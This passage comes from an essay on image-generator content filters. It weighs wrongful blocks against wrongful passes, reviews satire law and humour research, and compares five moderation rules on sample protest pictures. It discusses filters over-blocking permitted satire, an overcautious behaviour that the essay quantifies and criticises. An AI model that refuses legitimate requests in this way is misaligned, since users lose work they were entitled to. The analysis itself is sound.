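The ratio of wrongful to correct blocks depends mostly on the assumed rate of forbidden requests, which only the companies could measure. If 1 in 1,000 requests were forbidden, there would still be about five wrongful blocks for each correct one. The two would be equal only if the rate were about 1 in 200. The catch rate affects this ratio much less, but it determines how many forbidden pictures get out. If every forbidden request were of the kind that *AnimalFarm* tested, and the filters stopped only a third of them, as GPT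 Image 2 did, about 200,000 would get through each week instead of 6,000.

The same calculation changes the ranking of the two remedies. *AnimalFarm* gives the trained detector the higher score, 0.979 versus 0.962, but the published scores imply roughly 50 false alarms for it among the 3,650 innocent images, compared with three for depiction reversal. Applied to 3 billion requests of which 300,000 are forbidden, the trained detector would catch about 13,500 more forbidden pictures a week than depiction reversal, but would wrongly block something like 40 million permitted ones, compared with about 2.5 million. These projections are crude, because three false alarms are a small number to extrapolate from and most requests are nothing like the test pictures. Still, a score from a test set that is half hateful is a poor guide to performance on a service where hateful requests are rare.

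The number of checks matters for the same reason, since any check in OpenAI's chain can stop a picture. In the April test, checking requests as well as finished images caught another 60 forbidden pictures. The request check probably also refused some permitted requests that the image check would have allowed.

### When a block is worth its cost

Whether fifteen million wrongful blocks are too many depends on what the 294,000 pictures show. A company might accept that many if the pictures were credible threats against particular people, but it would be absurd to do so if they were rude cartoons. A simple rule from decision theory makes this comparison explicit.

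Let p be the probability that a picture breaks the rules, as well as the filter can estimate it. Let C_block be the cost of a wrongful block and C_pass the cost of a wrongful pass. If the company blocks the picture, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. If it lets the picture through, the expected cost is p × C_pass. Blocking is the better choice when the second is larger than the first, which happens when

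p > C_block / (C_block + C_pass).

If wrongly blocking an image is as bad as wrongly allowing one, the company should block only when a violation is more likely than not. If wrongly allowing an image is nine times as bad, the company should block whenever the probability of a violation is above 10%. If wrongly blocking an image is twice as bad, as someone might hold about political satire, the company should block only when that probability is at least two-thirds.

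In the example above, a blocked request had only about a 2% chance of being forbidden. By this rule, a company that treated all blocked requests alike would be justified only if it thought a wrongful pass was more than 51 times as bad as a wrongful block. That is easy to believe for a picture that threatens a named march on a named date, but much harder for a cartoon in which marchers get dirty, especially if the block stops a satirist while the joke is topical. A wrongly blocked user usually loses a minute and has to try again, but the harm is greater when no rewording will help.

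So a company shouldn't use one threshold for everything. It can set a low threshold for blocking threats and a high one for blocking insult and caricature, as long as neither changes with the target's politics. Wrongly allowing a clip that humiliates "No Kings" marchers should count as much in the formula as wrongly allowing the same clip about an anti-immigration march. The formula can't determine how much each error should count. A wrongful block harms the user and a wrongful pass harms the target, while the company that sets the threshold mostly faces complaints and bad press. Wrongful passes bring bad press more often, because a hateful picture is more likely to go viral than a refusal.

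The rule also works only if p is accurate. In the matched pair that *AnimalFarm* examined, the detector scored the caricature of a person at 0.73 and the same scene with a cat at 0.34. If those scores are read as probabilities, a company that considered wrongful blocks and wrongful passes equally bad would block the first picture and allow the second, though the insult is the same. It could catch both by lowering the threshold to 0.25, which amounts to treating a wrongful pass as three times as bad as a wrongful block, but it would then also block every innocent cartoon that scores between 0.25 and 0.5. A detector trained to recognise the insult in both pictures would avoid those extra wrongful blocks.

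## What changes when the image is a cartoon, a joke or a story

A company that is quick to block threats but reluctant to block caricatures is already treating cartoons as less harmful than lifelike pictures. People who defend mocking or violent cartoons of real groups usually make the same claim, and also argue that fiction asserts nothing about the world and that a ban would destroy something valuable. Each claim can be true when the others are false. For example, a joke that asserts nothing can still hurt someone, and a painting of a massacre can be valuable even though it upsets people.

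### What a parody asserts

In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a parody that nobody believed. Hustler, a pornographic magazine, had printed a fake advertisement for Campari in November 1983. In the liqueur's real advertisements, celebrities gave interviews about their "first time", which turned out to be their first taste of Campari. In the parody, Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, described his first time as drunken incest with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print at the bottom not to take it seriously.

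Falwell sued for libel and for deliberately inflicting emotional distress. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably read the ad as describing actual events, but it awarded him $200,000 for the distress. An appeals court upheld the award. It considered it irrelevant that the ad made no factual claim, since the question was whether publishing it was outrageous. That was a reasonable view of the injury, because a picture that everyone knows is invented can still humiliate the person in it, and the lack of a factual claim is no defence against a charge of cruelty.

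All eight justices who took part voted to reverse, without finding the parody harmless. Chief Justice Rehnquist called it a distant cousin of the political cartoon, "and a rather poor relation at that". His opinion held that public figures cannot recover damages for the distress such a caricature causes unless they prove that it made a false statement of fact, and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Without that rule, jurors could punish a cartoonist whose views they disliked by finding the work outrageous.

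Rehnquist read the ad as suggesting that Falwell was a hypocrite who preached only when drunk, and a reader could accept that opinion without believing the ad's outhouse story. Similarly, nobody who watches the "King Trump" clip thinks that a jet bombed New York with sewage, but the clip expresses the opinion that the marchers deserve it.

American courts protect fiction because it expresses ideas. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) concerned a California law against selling or renting certain violent video games to minors. The law covered games that let players kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault "an image of a human being". Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that games communicate ideas as books and films do, and that trying to separate politics from entertainment is dangerous. He quoted an older ruling: "What is one man's amusement,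 teaches another's doctrine." Anyone who uses that argument to defend a violent cartoon can't also claim that the cartoon means nothing.

Justice Alito, who agreed only with the result, had looked for the worst games on sale and found some in which players carried out the "ethnic cleansing" of African-Americans, Latinos or Jews. Scalia replied that disgust is no basis for restricting expression. He suspected that lawmakers who cited such games objected to their ideas and had little evidence of their effects. The First Amendment stops a state from acting on that objection, but a private company may, and it should when someone requests a game about murdering Jews.

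### Real people in an invented scene

An invented character's face, address and family belong to nobody outside the story, so what happens to him doesn't happen to a real person. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a sentence such as "Holmes lived in Baker Street" has an unspoken prefix, "In the Sherlock Holmes stories". With the prefix, the author isn't claiming that the events took place, but any names still refer to the same people. "In the cartoon, Trump drops sludge on Harry Sisson" is still about the real Trump and Sisson. The synthetic marchers around Sisson are a mixed case, because none of their faces belongs to a real person but the crowd is recognisably the "No Kings" movement.

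A Pennsylvania case shows that an artist's persona helps little when the victims are real. In April 2012 a Pittsburgh police officer, Michael Kosko, stopped a car driven by Jamal Knox, who sped off, crashed and ran. Police found heroin, cash and a loaded stolen gun. While Knox and his passenger, Rashee Beasley, were awaiting trial, they recorded a rap song against the police, and somebody else put it on YouTube. The song named Kosko and a detective, Daniel Zeltner, who were due to testify. Knox rapped that he knew when a shift ended and would attack "where you sleep". Kosko said the song was one reason he left the force and moved away. Zeltner received time off and a security detail.

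A judge convicted Knox of making terroristic threats and intimidating witnesses. On appeal, in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamal Knox*, Chief Justice Saylor (2018) accepted much of the argument about art. He agreed that rappers adopt personas, that violent boasts are common in many kinds of music, and that listeners often can't reasonably take them as real plans. Knox's song had some marks of fiction, including the stage name "Mayhem Mal" and an apparently fanciful "ghetto superstar committee", but Saylor thought other details outweighed them. Knox had dedicated the first verse to the two officers, complained about money taken in a recent arrest, and rapped that he would make the city believe him.

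Saylor also refused to exempt a whole genre. He reasoned that if the label "gangsta rap" settled the matter, the Constitution would protect any threat, however severe, that somebody set to that music. The same reasoning applies to anime, memes and plush toys, because an image-maker could otherwise make any threat permissible by drawing it as a cartoon.

Saylor's finding that the lyrics contained no political or social commentary is a weak point in the decision, because he had set aside Beasley's verse to avoid holding Beasley's threats against Knox. That verse contains the line closest to commentary, that the police "bring us no peace". Rap artists and scholars who supported Knox later argued that even casual listeners would recognise a homage to a famous protest song by the group N.W.A. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. I think the conviction was right, because Knox's song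 named two witnesses, which a tribute to N.W.A. doesn't require.

### Whether a joke makes prejudice easier

Much of the research on whether comedy makes contempt less harmful suggests that it doesn't. Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson set out their "prejudiced norm theory" in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (2004). In their theory, a joke signals that people may treat its subject lightly. Listeners who go along with it stop judging the content critically and infer that those around them accept contempt for the group. People who already dislike the group are the most likely to go along. On this account, the joke doesn't make anyone prejudiced, but it makes these people feel free to show a prejudice they would normally hide.

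The theory grew out of experiments on sexist jokes. In the first of three experiments in *Effects of Sexist Humor on Tolerance of Sexist Events* (2000), people with hostile attitudes to women were more tolerant of a sexist incident after reading sexist jokes than after reading neutral jokes or serious sexist remarks. Newswise's *Sexist Humor No Laughing Matter, Researcher Says* describes a later experiment in which men divided funding cuts among student organisations. After exposure to sexist humour, the more sexist men cut a women's organisation more heavily and believed the other participants would approve.

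Ford's group then tested jokes about Muslims. They asked 101 Americans to imagine working in a clothes shop where colleagues told two anti-Muslim jokes among neutral ones, told only neutral jokes, or made serious remarks with the same anti-Muslim message. In the scenario, a manager then kept a new employee away from customers because she wore a burqa, and participants were asked how bad they would feel if they had done the same. After the anti-Muslim jokes, more prejudiced participants expected to feel much less bad than less prejudiced ones (a standardized slope of −0.63, where 0 means no relationship). The slope was −0.17 after the serious remarks and −0.07 after the neutral jokes, neither reliably different from zero.

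In a second experiment, 205 people played a prison warden deciding how much food, fresh air and company to allow prisoners. The link between prejudice and harsh treatment of Muslim prisoners was stronger after anti-Muslim jokes (−0.68) than after neutral ones (−0.36). Jokes about terrorists strengthened that link nearly as much (−0.62), although they didn't affect the treatment of terrorists. A cartoon can therefore affect how people treat a group it doesn't name, if they already connect that group with its target.

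These experiments only partly support the theory's explanation. In the shop study, the researchers also asked participants how far other people would tolerate the manager's behaviour, which is the "norm" in the theory's name, but the answers did not differ reliably among the three conditions. The participants were also imagining how they would feel or act, and few admitted to much prejudice.

Ford and others think that jokes release prejudice only against groups whose standing is in dispute. People already feel free to despise terrorists, so a joke adds nothing. Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford tested this in *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice* (2019). They ran the study in Santiago, Chile, where residents thought prejudice against politicians was completely acceptable but were divided about gay men. Jokes about gay men made prejudice against them more acceptable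 than serious insults did. Jokes about politicians did not have this effect. This gives a reason, apart from free speech, to worry less about a cartoon of excrement falling on Mike Johnson than about one of snakes in skullcaps.

Thomae and Viki reported in 2013, from a study of 107 men, that those with hostile attitudes to women were more willing to commit a hypothetical rape after reading sexist jokes, but the result has not held up. McLatchie and Thomae (2023), in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, repeated the study twice with 530 men in all, after publishing their plan. The effect of the jokes grew with a man's hostility in the original study but shrank slightly with it in both repeats. Taking the three studies together, the results were about 25 times more probable if the jokes had no such effect than if they did. The repeats had no checks on whether participants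 were paying attention, and participants found even the neutral jokes rather sexist, which may have blurred the comparison. Even so, the 2013 result is not good evidence that jokes cause violence.

In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025) showed 384 people a clip of just over a minute by the American comedian Anthony Jeselnik. The clip contained either jokes that demeaned women or equally offensive jokes about babies on aeroplanes. The sexist clip did not substantially change how far viewers agreed with patronising beliefs about women, but it slightly lowered women's interest in taking a leadership role. It had no such effect on men.

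None of these studies tested jokes about protesters. American partisans already say openly that they dislike the other side, so by Ford's reasoning a joke may release little that people were holding back. But most people still publicly reject beating marchers, so a joke might make approval of it easier to voice. The Weber result suggests that a clip like "King Trump" might also make some people less willing to march. Researchers could test this cheaply, and a company would learn more from that than from another survey of whether viewers found the clip funny.

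### Stories, labels and cartoon blows

Stories change beliefs too, even when readers know the events are invented. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, which Green and Brock called transportation, the more they agreed with beliefs the story implied, such as those about restricting psychiatric patients. Absorbed readers also noticed fewer details that seemed false. Telling readers that the story was fiction rather than fact made no difference.

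A story's effect on belief may grow over time. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, had 81 people read either a story containing false claims about the real world or a control story. Those who read the false claims believed them more than the control group did, and those questioned two weeks later believed them more strongly than those questioned right after reading. Readers seem to remember the claim and forget that it came from a story.

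Across many studies, stories have a modest persuasive effect on average. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found correlations between exposure to a story and agreement with it of 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the differences among people. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five results. The pooled evidence was mixed on whether it matters that a story is fictional. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which pooled 25 studies of health messages, found a smaller correlation of 0.063. In those studies, audio and video stories had a reliable effect, but printed ones did not.

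Readers distinguish fiction from fakery. Appel and Maleckar's *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* examines how a text's effect changes when it is presented as fact, fiction or fake. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2013) explains that a story can become less engaging and less persuasive once readers know that its author tried to deceive them. Honestly labeling an image as a cartoon therefore can't be expected to weaken its effect as exposing a hoax does, because viewers have no deception to be angry about.

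A 19-second clip of a jet and sludge has little story, and few viewers will be absorbed in it as Green and Brock's readers were. The research applies better to a series, such as the Instagram account whose invented clips show pastors and fruit sellers confronting immigration agents week after week.

The claim about harm also covers cartoon violence. In a 1963 experiment, the psychologist Albert Bandura and two colleagues had nursery-school children watch an adult attack a large inflatable doll in person, on film, or in a "cartoon" where the attacker wore a black cat costume on a painted set. The researchers then mildly frustrated the children and scored how aggressively they played. The average scores were 83 for the live attack, 92 for the film and 99 for the cartoon, against 54 for children who had seen no attack. The three groups that saw an attack did not differ reliably from one another,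 so the experiment found no protective effect from the cat costume.

Research on games had similar results. Craig Anderson, the psychologist whose work California mainly relied on in Brown, had testified elsewhere that violent games affect children about as much as television violence does. He said researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny and Road Runner cartoons, and even from a picture of a gun. The U.S. Supreme Court cited this to show that California had no reason to single out games. It also described the effects as tiny, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing.

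If Anderson was right, a cartoon style does not make violence safer, but the short-term effect of either style is too small to justify much restriction. Hitting a doll and feeling aggressive are also very different from wanting the police to beat a particular group. The one harm a cartoon style plainly removes is deception. Some viewers cheered the invented immigration raids because they thought they were real, and nobody will think that about a cartoon of rabbits carrying out a raid.

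### What a ban would destroy

The best argument for allowing cruel pictures is that some of them are among the most useful ever made. Rehnquist's example was Thomas Nast, who spent years in *Harper's Weekly* attacking William "Boss" Tweed and the corrupt ring that ran New York City. Nast meant to injure. One writer Rehnquist quoted credited the cartoons' success to their emotional impact and noted that they continually went "beyond the bounds of good taste". Dante was crueller centuries earlier, when he put a recent pope upside down in hell with the soles of his feet on fire.

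Satire can also appear to degrade a group in order to defend it. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift recommended that the Irish poor sell their babies as food for the rich. He was attacking the landlords and economists who already treated the Irish as livestock, and a milder essay would have been a weaker attack. A checker that considered only the literal proposal would mistake the essay for an attack on the Irish.

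Artists who paint massacres need to show the violence for the same reason. In Francisco Goya's *The Third of May 1808*, French soldiers shoot Spanish prisoners at close range, beside the bodies of those already dead. Goya lit the face of a terrified man in a white shirt and turned the soldiers' faces away. A rule against showing a real group being slaughtered would forbid the painting, even though it makes viewers pity the victims.

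The graphic novel *Maus*, in which Art Spiegelman tells his father's story of surviving Auschwitz, breaks an even more common rule by drawing Jews as mice and Germans as cats. Spiegelman took the metaphor from the Nazis and opened the book with Hitler's remark that the Jews are a race but not human. The mice worry about money, quarrel with their sons and grieve, so by the end the metaphor is absurd. OpenAI's written exception for art covers gore but not hateful content, so a user who wanted a page like this would have to rely on the exception for criticism and education.

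These examples don't show that every vicious picture has value. Rehnquist conceded that public debate would lose little if a principled standard could separate the Falwell parody from Nast's cartoons, but he doubted that one exists. A company faces the same difficulty when its staff or software must decide which requests are art. Its refusal is less restrictive than a jury's verdict, because the user keeps the right to draw the picture by hand. But that right is less useful to people who can't draw, for whom generators have made visual satire possible.

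### Paul Gosar's anime video

All three defences came up together in November 2021, a year before image generators were widely available. Paul Gosar, a Republican congressman from Arizona, posted a roughly 90-second edit of the opening titles of *Attack on Titan*, a Japanese animated series in which soldiers fight man-eating giants. Gosar's staff had pasted his face onto a hero who strikes a giant in the neck with a sword, and the face of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, onto the giant. In another shot the hero attacks President Joe Biden. Real footage of migrants and border agents ran between the animated scenes.

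Gosar's digital director said that everyone needed to relax and that the left didn't understand memes. Gosar said that the cartoon symbolized the fight over immigration policy, with the hero attacking the monster of open borders, and that he did not support violence against anyone. Twitter labeled the post as breaking its rules on hateful conduct but left it up because the public might have an interest in seeing it. Gosar later deleted it.

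On 17 November the House of Representatives voted 223 to 207 to censure him and remove him from his two committees, one of which he shared with Ocasio-Cortez. Only two Republicans voted for it. The resolution stated that depictions of violence can lead to actual violence against officials, and cited the attack on the Capitol ten months earlier.

Gosar was right that the video did not claim to show a real event. But it is hard to accept that it was only about policy, because he could have labeled the giant "open borders". His staff used a colleague's face instead, and that made the video news. The evidence of harm is weaker than the House implied, since no study shows that a clip like this leads viewers to attack anyone. But Ocasio-Cortez already received threats, and she had to work in the same building as a man who had shared a fantasy of killing her. As in Knox, the real name and the shared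 workplace matter more than the cartoon violence.

The House was judging a member's conduct, so its vote doesn't settle what a generator should draw. Twitter's notice is more relevant. It was an odd compromise between the company's judgment that the video was hateful and its view that people should be able to see how a congressman behaves. A generator's operator has no such public interest to weigh, because voters can't learn anything from a picture that doesn't exist yet.

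The same standard has to apply when the target is on the right. In May 2017 the comedian Kathy Griffin posed for a photograph holding a fake severed head of Donald Trump. She apologised, and CNN dropped her from its New Year's Eve programme. Like Gosar, she had shown the killing of a named politician, and the blood wasn't needed to make any argument.

The Public Theater's *Julius Caesar* in New York the following month was different. Its Caesar looked like Trump, and the conspirators stabbed him to death on stage. Delta Air Lines and Bank of America withdrew their support. But the second half of Shakespeare's play is about the disaster the killers bring on themselves and Rome, so an audience that stayed to the end watched a warning against assassination. Without that context, a single frame of the stabbing would look much like Gosar's video.

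### Arrest footage with the assault added

*Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* (Harrison Dupré, October 2026) describes TikTok videos found by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content. The makers took footage of real arrests, apparently shot for reality television, and used AI to show police officers kissing and groping the people in custody, most of them women and often in handcuffs. In some clips the victims smile, as if they welcomed it. The makers put these scenes before longer videos of the arrests, probably to keep people watching.

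Some of the clips came with an AI label and a note saying that they were for "entertainment use only with no harmful implication". The note makes the videos sound like fiction, but they have no invented world, characters or plot. The road, the car, the officer and the frightened woman are all real, and the maker has added one event that never happened. Viewers would naturally conclude that this officer assaulted this woman. Hustler's small print merely confirmed what any reader could see, while this note contradicts what the videos show.

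The clips also fail on the other two claims. They accuse a real officer of a crime and sexualise a real prisoner, only to hold a viewer's attention for a few more seconds. TikTok removed the examples Harrison Dupré sent it and pointed to its rules on labelling. An accurate label would stop people believing the assault happened, but strangers would still be watching a depiction of the woman being assaulted.

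A fictional picture can also contain real recordings. Xerias added the sludge to Sisson's own footage, and Gosar's staff mixed border footage with animation. Viewers can tell from the impossible parts, such as a flying congressman, that neither video as a whole is a record of real events. A subtly altered picture of an arrest has no such clues, so it can deceive almost anyone.

### Target or setting

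Most fiction that contains a real group is not about harming it. A crime series needs police officers, some of whom will die, and a novel about the civil rights movement needs marchers whom the police beat. These stories use the group as part of their setting. Gosar's video used a real person as its target. Several questions help to distinguish the two:

- Could invented people, or a different group, take the victims' place without spoiling the picture?
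- Does anything in it point to a person, address, workplace or coming event outside the story?
- Do the group's members have aims and feelings of their own, or do they appear only so that something can happen to them?
- Does the artist want viewers to side with the victims or to enjoy what happens to them?
- Does the picture contain recordings of actual people?

The crime series passes easily, because it could be about any police force and the dead officers have colleagues who mourn them. The altered arrests fail on nearly every count. The "King Trump" clip also fails, because the joke depends on the marchers' cause, the marchers do nothing but get dirty, and one of them is a real man. It fails less badly because it doesn't point to a future event. Goya's prisoners can't be replaced either, since the painting commemorates particular executions, but Goya is on their side. We therefore need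 the question about sympathy to tell whether a picture is against a real group, once the question about replacement has established that it is about one.

Some cases stay unclear, such as a request for scenes from a zombie game in which the zombies carry the placards of a real movement. The same screenshot could be a joke about mindless followers or a fantasy of killing opponents. The game would play the same without the placards, which suggests that the movement is only scenery. But in that case, the placards only serve to show the player whom to imagine shooting.

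The age of an event creates a similar difficulty. Film-makers have restaged the Peterloo massacre of 1819, in which cavalry charged a crowd in Manchester, and viewers don't take these films as a threat to modern demonstrators. A restaging of a shooting at last week's march could frighten people at the next one, even if its maker supported the marchers. It isn't obvious how many years must pass before an attack on a group can be restaged as history.

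Invented species are another problem. A fantasy artist may draw greedy goblins with hooked noses and insist that they are only goblins, while many viewers see an old caricature of Jews. The question about replacement doesn't help here, because the artist will say that the picture never showed a real group.

The user's identity can also reverse the answer. An organiser of the "No Kings" rallies might ask for almost the same picture that Xerias made, a crowned president emptying sewage over a crowd, and print it on a poster with the words "This is what he thinks of you". The marchers would then be using the image to accuse the president of contempt for them, though the generator's operator would have received much the same request from the organiser as from Xerias.

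## Five possible rules tested on the same cases

An operator may get nearly the same request from a protest organiser and from someone who wants to mock the protest, with only a written rule to go by. Lawyers, scholars and companies have defended at least five kinds of rule for such pictures:

- The protected-groups rule forbids hateful depictions of groups defined by a listed trait, such as race, religion, sex or disability.
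- The threats rule forbids threats and incitement against anyone.
- The dehumanization rule forbids pictures that present any real group as less than human.
- The context rule forbids pictures that are likely to cause harm in the circumstances.
- The legality rule forbids only what the law forbids, and labels everything else as AI-made.

Companies usually combine several of these rules. OpenAI, for example, applies a protected-groups rule to its models and a threats rule to its customers. Testing each rule alone shows what it would stop and miss.

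### The case for each rule

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives the best-known defence of the idea behind the protected-groups rule in *Dignity and Defamation*. By dignity he means a person's standing as an equal member of society. He argues that members of a minority need some assurance that other people will treat them as equals when they work, shop or worship, and that posters calling them animals or criminals weaken that assurance. Waldron recalls that an English court in the late 1970s jailed a man who had put up posters around Leamington Spa showing Black Britons as apes. The judge told him that a multiracial society cannot work if people are free to denigrate fellow citizens "in bestial terms".

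For Waldron, the immediate aim of hate speech laws is to reduce the visible hatred that minorities have to live among. He does not try to prove that these laws reduce violence, so the gaps in the psychological evidence do little to weaken his case. He worries more about printed and posted material than about spoken insults because it stays in view, and generators produce that kind of material. But he does not think the law should protect people from offence. A poster calling all Muslims terrorists attacks the standing of Muslims, but mockery of the Prophet attacks a belief, so he would not ban it.

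Nadine Strossen, a law professor and former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, would let governments punish much less speech. In a talk recorded in the Open Society Foundations' *Book Launch—Hate* (2018), she argued that officials must never punish a message merely because people hate it. They may punish any speech that directly causes specific, imminent and serious harm, such as true threats and intentional incitement. The threats rule applies that standard to a private company.

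In *Autonomy and Free Speech* (2011), the law professor C. Edwin Baker explains why threats differ from other harmful speech. He held that each person has a right to make decisions about herself, which includes trying to persuade, offend or condemn others. Suppose Alice sincerely convinces Carol that Carol's spouse, Betty, is worthless, and Carol leaves. Betty suffers, but Carol made the decision and could have ignored Alice. A threat tries to take the decision away from the person who hears it. By this reasoning, a sludge cartoon may persuade neighbours to despise some marchers, but a picture of what awaits the marchers on Saturday puts pressure on their own decision to march.

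The dehumanization rule drops the list of traits. One argument for it is that surveys linking blatant dehumanization with support for violence found the link for enemy soldiers and criminals too. Another is that it restricts political debate very little. *Libel and Legitimacy* (Waldron, 2009) sets out four ways of saying that the people an anti-discrimination law protects don't deserve that protection. The mildest is to deny that governments owe everyone equal concern. Next come a racial theory, a comparison with animals, and a comparison with the sort of animals "we would normally seek to exterminate". Waldron says existing hate speech laws almost always restrict the last, but most are written to leave a lawful way to express roughly the same view. Under the dehumanization rule, a user who can't get a picture of marchers as rats can still ask for one in which they look foolish or wrong.

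The context rule is based on the fact that the same picture can be harmless one week and deadly another. The Rabat factors are one version of it. The Dangerous Speech Project, founded by the legal scholar Susan Benesch, has another in its guide *Dangerous Speech*. The guide defines dangerous speech as any statement or picture that can make its audience more likely to attack members of another group, or to approve when others do. An analyst looks at the message, audience, context, speaker and medium, and places the expression on a scale of danger. Only an inflammatory message and an audience ready to accept it are always necessary. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) makes the same point: "The message by itself cannot make speech dangerous".

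Benesch's approach also covers pictures that the other rules miss. Her project finds that dangerous speech often works through fear, by accusing the other group of planning an attack so that violence looks like self-defence. A realistic picture of marchers carrying rifles towards a quiet suburb insults nobody and shows nobody as an animal, but it may be more dangerous than pictures of sludge. However, the guide opposes censorship and recommends teaching audiences to resist such messages, so a company that used the framework to refuse pictures would be using it for a purpose its creators reject.

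Supporters of the legality rule distrust anyone's discretion, including a company's. They want legislatures and courts to decide what people may not say, because both decide in public and voters can replace the legislators. *Hate-Speech Bans are at Odds with Central Principles of Liberalism* (2024) argues that even a state may ban a communication only if making it is a serious wrong apart from what it communicates. The label then stands in for Strossen's preferred remedy, counterspeech, which is any speech that answers a hateful message or weakens its effect. A label is poor counterspeech because it covers only how somebody made a picture, not whether its message is fair.

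### Waldron's dispute with Baker and Strossen

Waldron admits that hate speech laws take something real from racists, since the hateful version of the message may be the one they care about most. Baker would let the state stop people from acting on their values when this harms others, but would leave them free to express those values. Waldron objects that this distinction makes sense only if words can't destroy the things that actions can, and that an appeal to autonomy alone doesn't show that.

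In the 2011 article, Baker accepts that speech often does more harm than many crimes, but says its harm is different because it comes about through a listener who was free to disagree. In *Hate Speech*, Baker (2008) conceded that respect for autonomy would not persuade many people, himself included, if failing to ban hate speech contributed substantially to ethnic violence or genocide. He doubted that evidence for this would appear, and thought bans were more likely to raise the risk than lower it.

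Strossen (2016) objects in *Freedom of Speech and Equality* that all kinds of offensive speech hurt people's sense of identity, dignity and security, so anyone who bans hate speech for that reason must either ban the rest or find a way to tell them apart. She thinks that words like "hate" are too vague for this and that officials will use the vagueness against their critics and against minorities. Waldron answers by distinguishing people's standing from their feelings. He agrees that this distinction is hard to apply, but says that courts make delicate judgements about rights all the time and that careful laws include safeguards. In Britain, for instance, prosecutions under such laws need the Attorney General's consent.

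Strossen points to how hate speech laws have worked. She cites a Human Rights Watch report which found that India's law fell disproportionately on dissidents and critics of the government. Germany before Hitler had strong hate speech laws and convicted Nazis under them, and the Nazis used the trials for publicity. But in a debate in Brussels, the EU commissioner Věra Jourová agreed with her that intolerance was rising despite strict laws, and concluded that Europe needed stricter ones. Strossen admitted that she did not know how to disprove that.

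*Hate Speech, Dignity and Self-Respect* raises a different difficulty for Waldron, which is that citizens get their standing from many sources besides what others say about them. The marchers in the "King Trump" clip, for example, still had their votes, their jobs and the right to march again.

All of these writers were discussing what governments may punish. A generator's refusal restricts the user much less, since they can draw the picture by hand or try a competitor. But it also lacks Waldron's safeguards. A filter decides in seconds without giving reasons, and the user normally has nobody to appeal to.

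### Seven requests about protesters

The table shows what each rule alone would do if a user asked for seven pictures of a protest movement that viewers will recognise. The context column assumes that whoever applies the rule knows the circumstances, and the legality column uses American law.

| Request | Protected-groups rule | Threats rule | Dehumanization rule | Context rule | Legality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
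| Marchers appear as a flock of sheep | Make | Make | Refuse, if read literally | Make | Make and label |
| Sludge pours over marchers | Make | Make | Make | Usually make | Make and label |
| Police club marchers in a slapstick cartoon | Make | Make | Make | Depends on recent events | Make and label |
| Exterminators kill marchers drawn as rats | Make | Make | Refuse | Depends on the audience | Make and label |
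| A car runs over marchers in a realistic video | Make | Make | Make | Depends on recent attacks | Make and label |
| Police club marchers, with the time and place of the next march | Make | Refuse | Make | Refuse | Refuse |
| Soldiers shoot a crowd in a film scene about a historical massacre | Make | Make | Make | Make | Make and label |

The protected-groups rule allows all seven pictures, because political opinion isn't on the usual list of protected characteristics. It even allows the picture that announces where marchers can expect a beating, so a company could hardly use this rule alone.

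Only the dehumanization rule would block the cartoon of marchers as sheep. Haslam's animalistic dehumanization involves denying people human qualities such as rationality, and the cartoon shows the marchers as lacking it. But the Dangerous Speech Project warns that not every animal comparison is dangerous. Speakers who want violence tend to choose creatures that their audience finds repulsive, threatening or deserving of death. The cartoon also makes a claim that people could dispute, that the marchers follow their leaders without thinking. A company could narrow the rule to vermin, disease and killing. Its generator would then make the sheep cartoon, but it would also make the Obama video unless the rule also covered animals with a history of use against a particular group, such as apes.

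The dehumanization rule fails worst elsewhere in its column. A generator following this rule would refuse a cartoon of sheep but make a lifelike video of a car ploughing into a crowd, because the video shows the victims as human.

Four of the five rules would allow that video. It is not a threat, because it points to no coming event, and it doesn't urge anyone to act. But viewers could copy what it shows, which they could hardly do with sewage dropped from a fighter jet. In August 2017 a man drove into a crowd of counter-protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia, and killed a woman. The context rule allows that history to be considered. Most companies would probably refuse a graphic version anyway, under gore rules that apply whoever the victims are. This is also the only request for which the label makes a real difference, since viewers who believe that somebody has just run down a crowd may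 panic or look for revenge.

The slapstick clubbing is a hard case for the context rule. Research on jokes and cartoon violence gives little reason to think that the comic style makes the scene harmless, but there is no evidence that one such cartoon makes anybody violent. The context rule would presumably allow the cartoon in an ordinary week, but not in a week when police had put marchers in hospital, because the cartoon would then be inviting viewers to laugh at actual injuries.

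On the Dangerous Speech Project's scale, the message of the rat image is plainly inflammatory, because people who find vermin in their homes try to kill them all. But the danger depends on the audience, and the image may be merely disgusting to people with no wish to hurt marchers. A generator following the threats rule would make it for either audience, and under American law it is a lawful insult.

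Three rules prohibit the picture when it includes the time and place of the next march, which could easily be a mistake. The organisers might want a poster of police clubbing marchers, with "Saturday, noon, City Hall" underneath, to draw a bigger crowd. Protest movements have long used their opponents' violence in their advertising. The words around the date usually make the picture's meaning clear, but a user may add them after downloading it.

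All five rules allow the massacre scene, but they agree only while it stays historical. If the user asks for Peterloo with this year's placards, the picture would show present-day marchers being killed.

Almost all of the five rules allow the sludge image because none forbids degradation in itself. Google's ban on insults would prohibit it. Waldron could be read as supporting a refusal if the image denied the marchers' standing as citizens, and a president soiling people for protesting comes closer to that than a stranger doing so. But Waldron has a reason for treating political groups differently, which matters once the target changes.

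### The same requests with other targets

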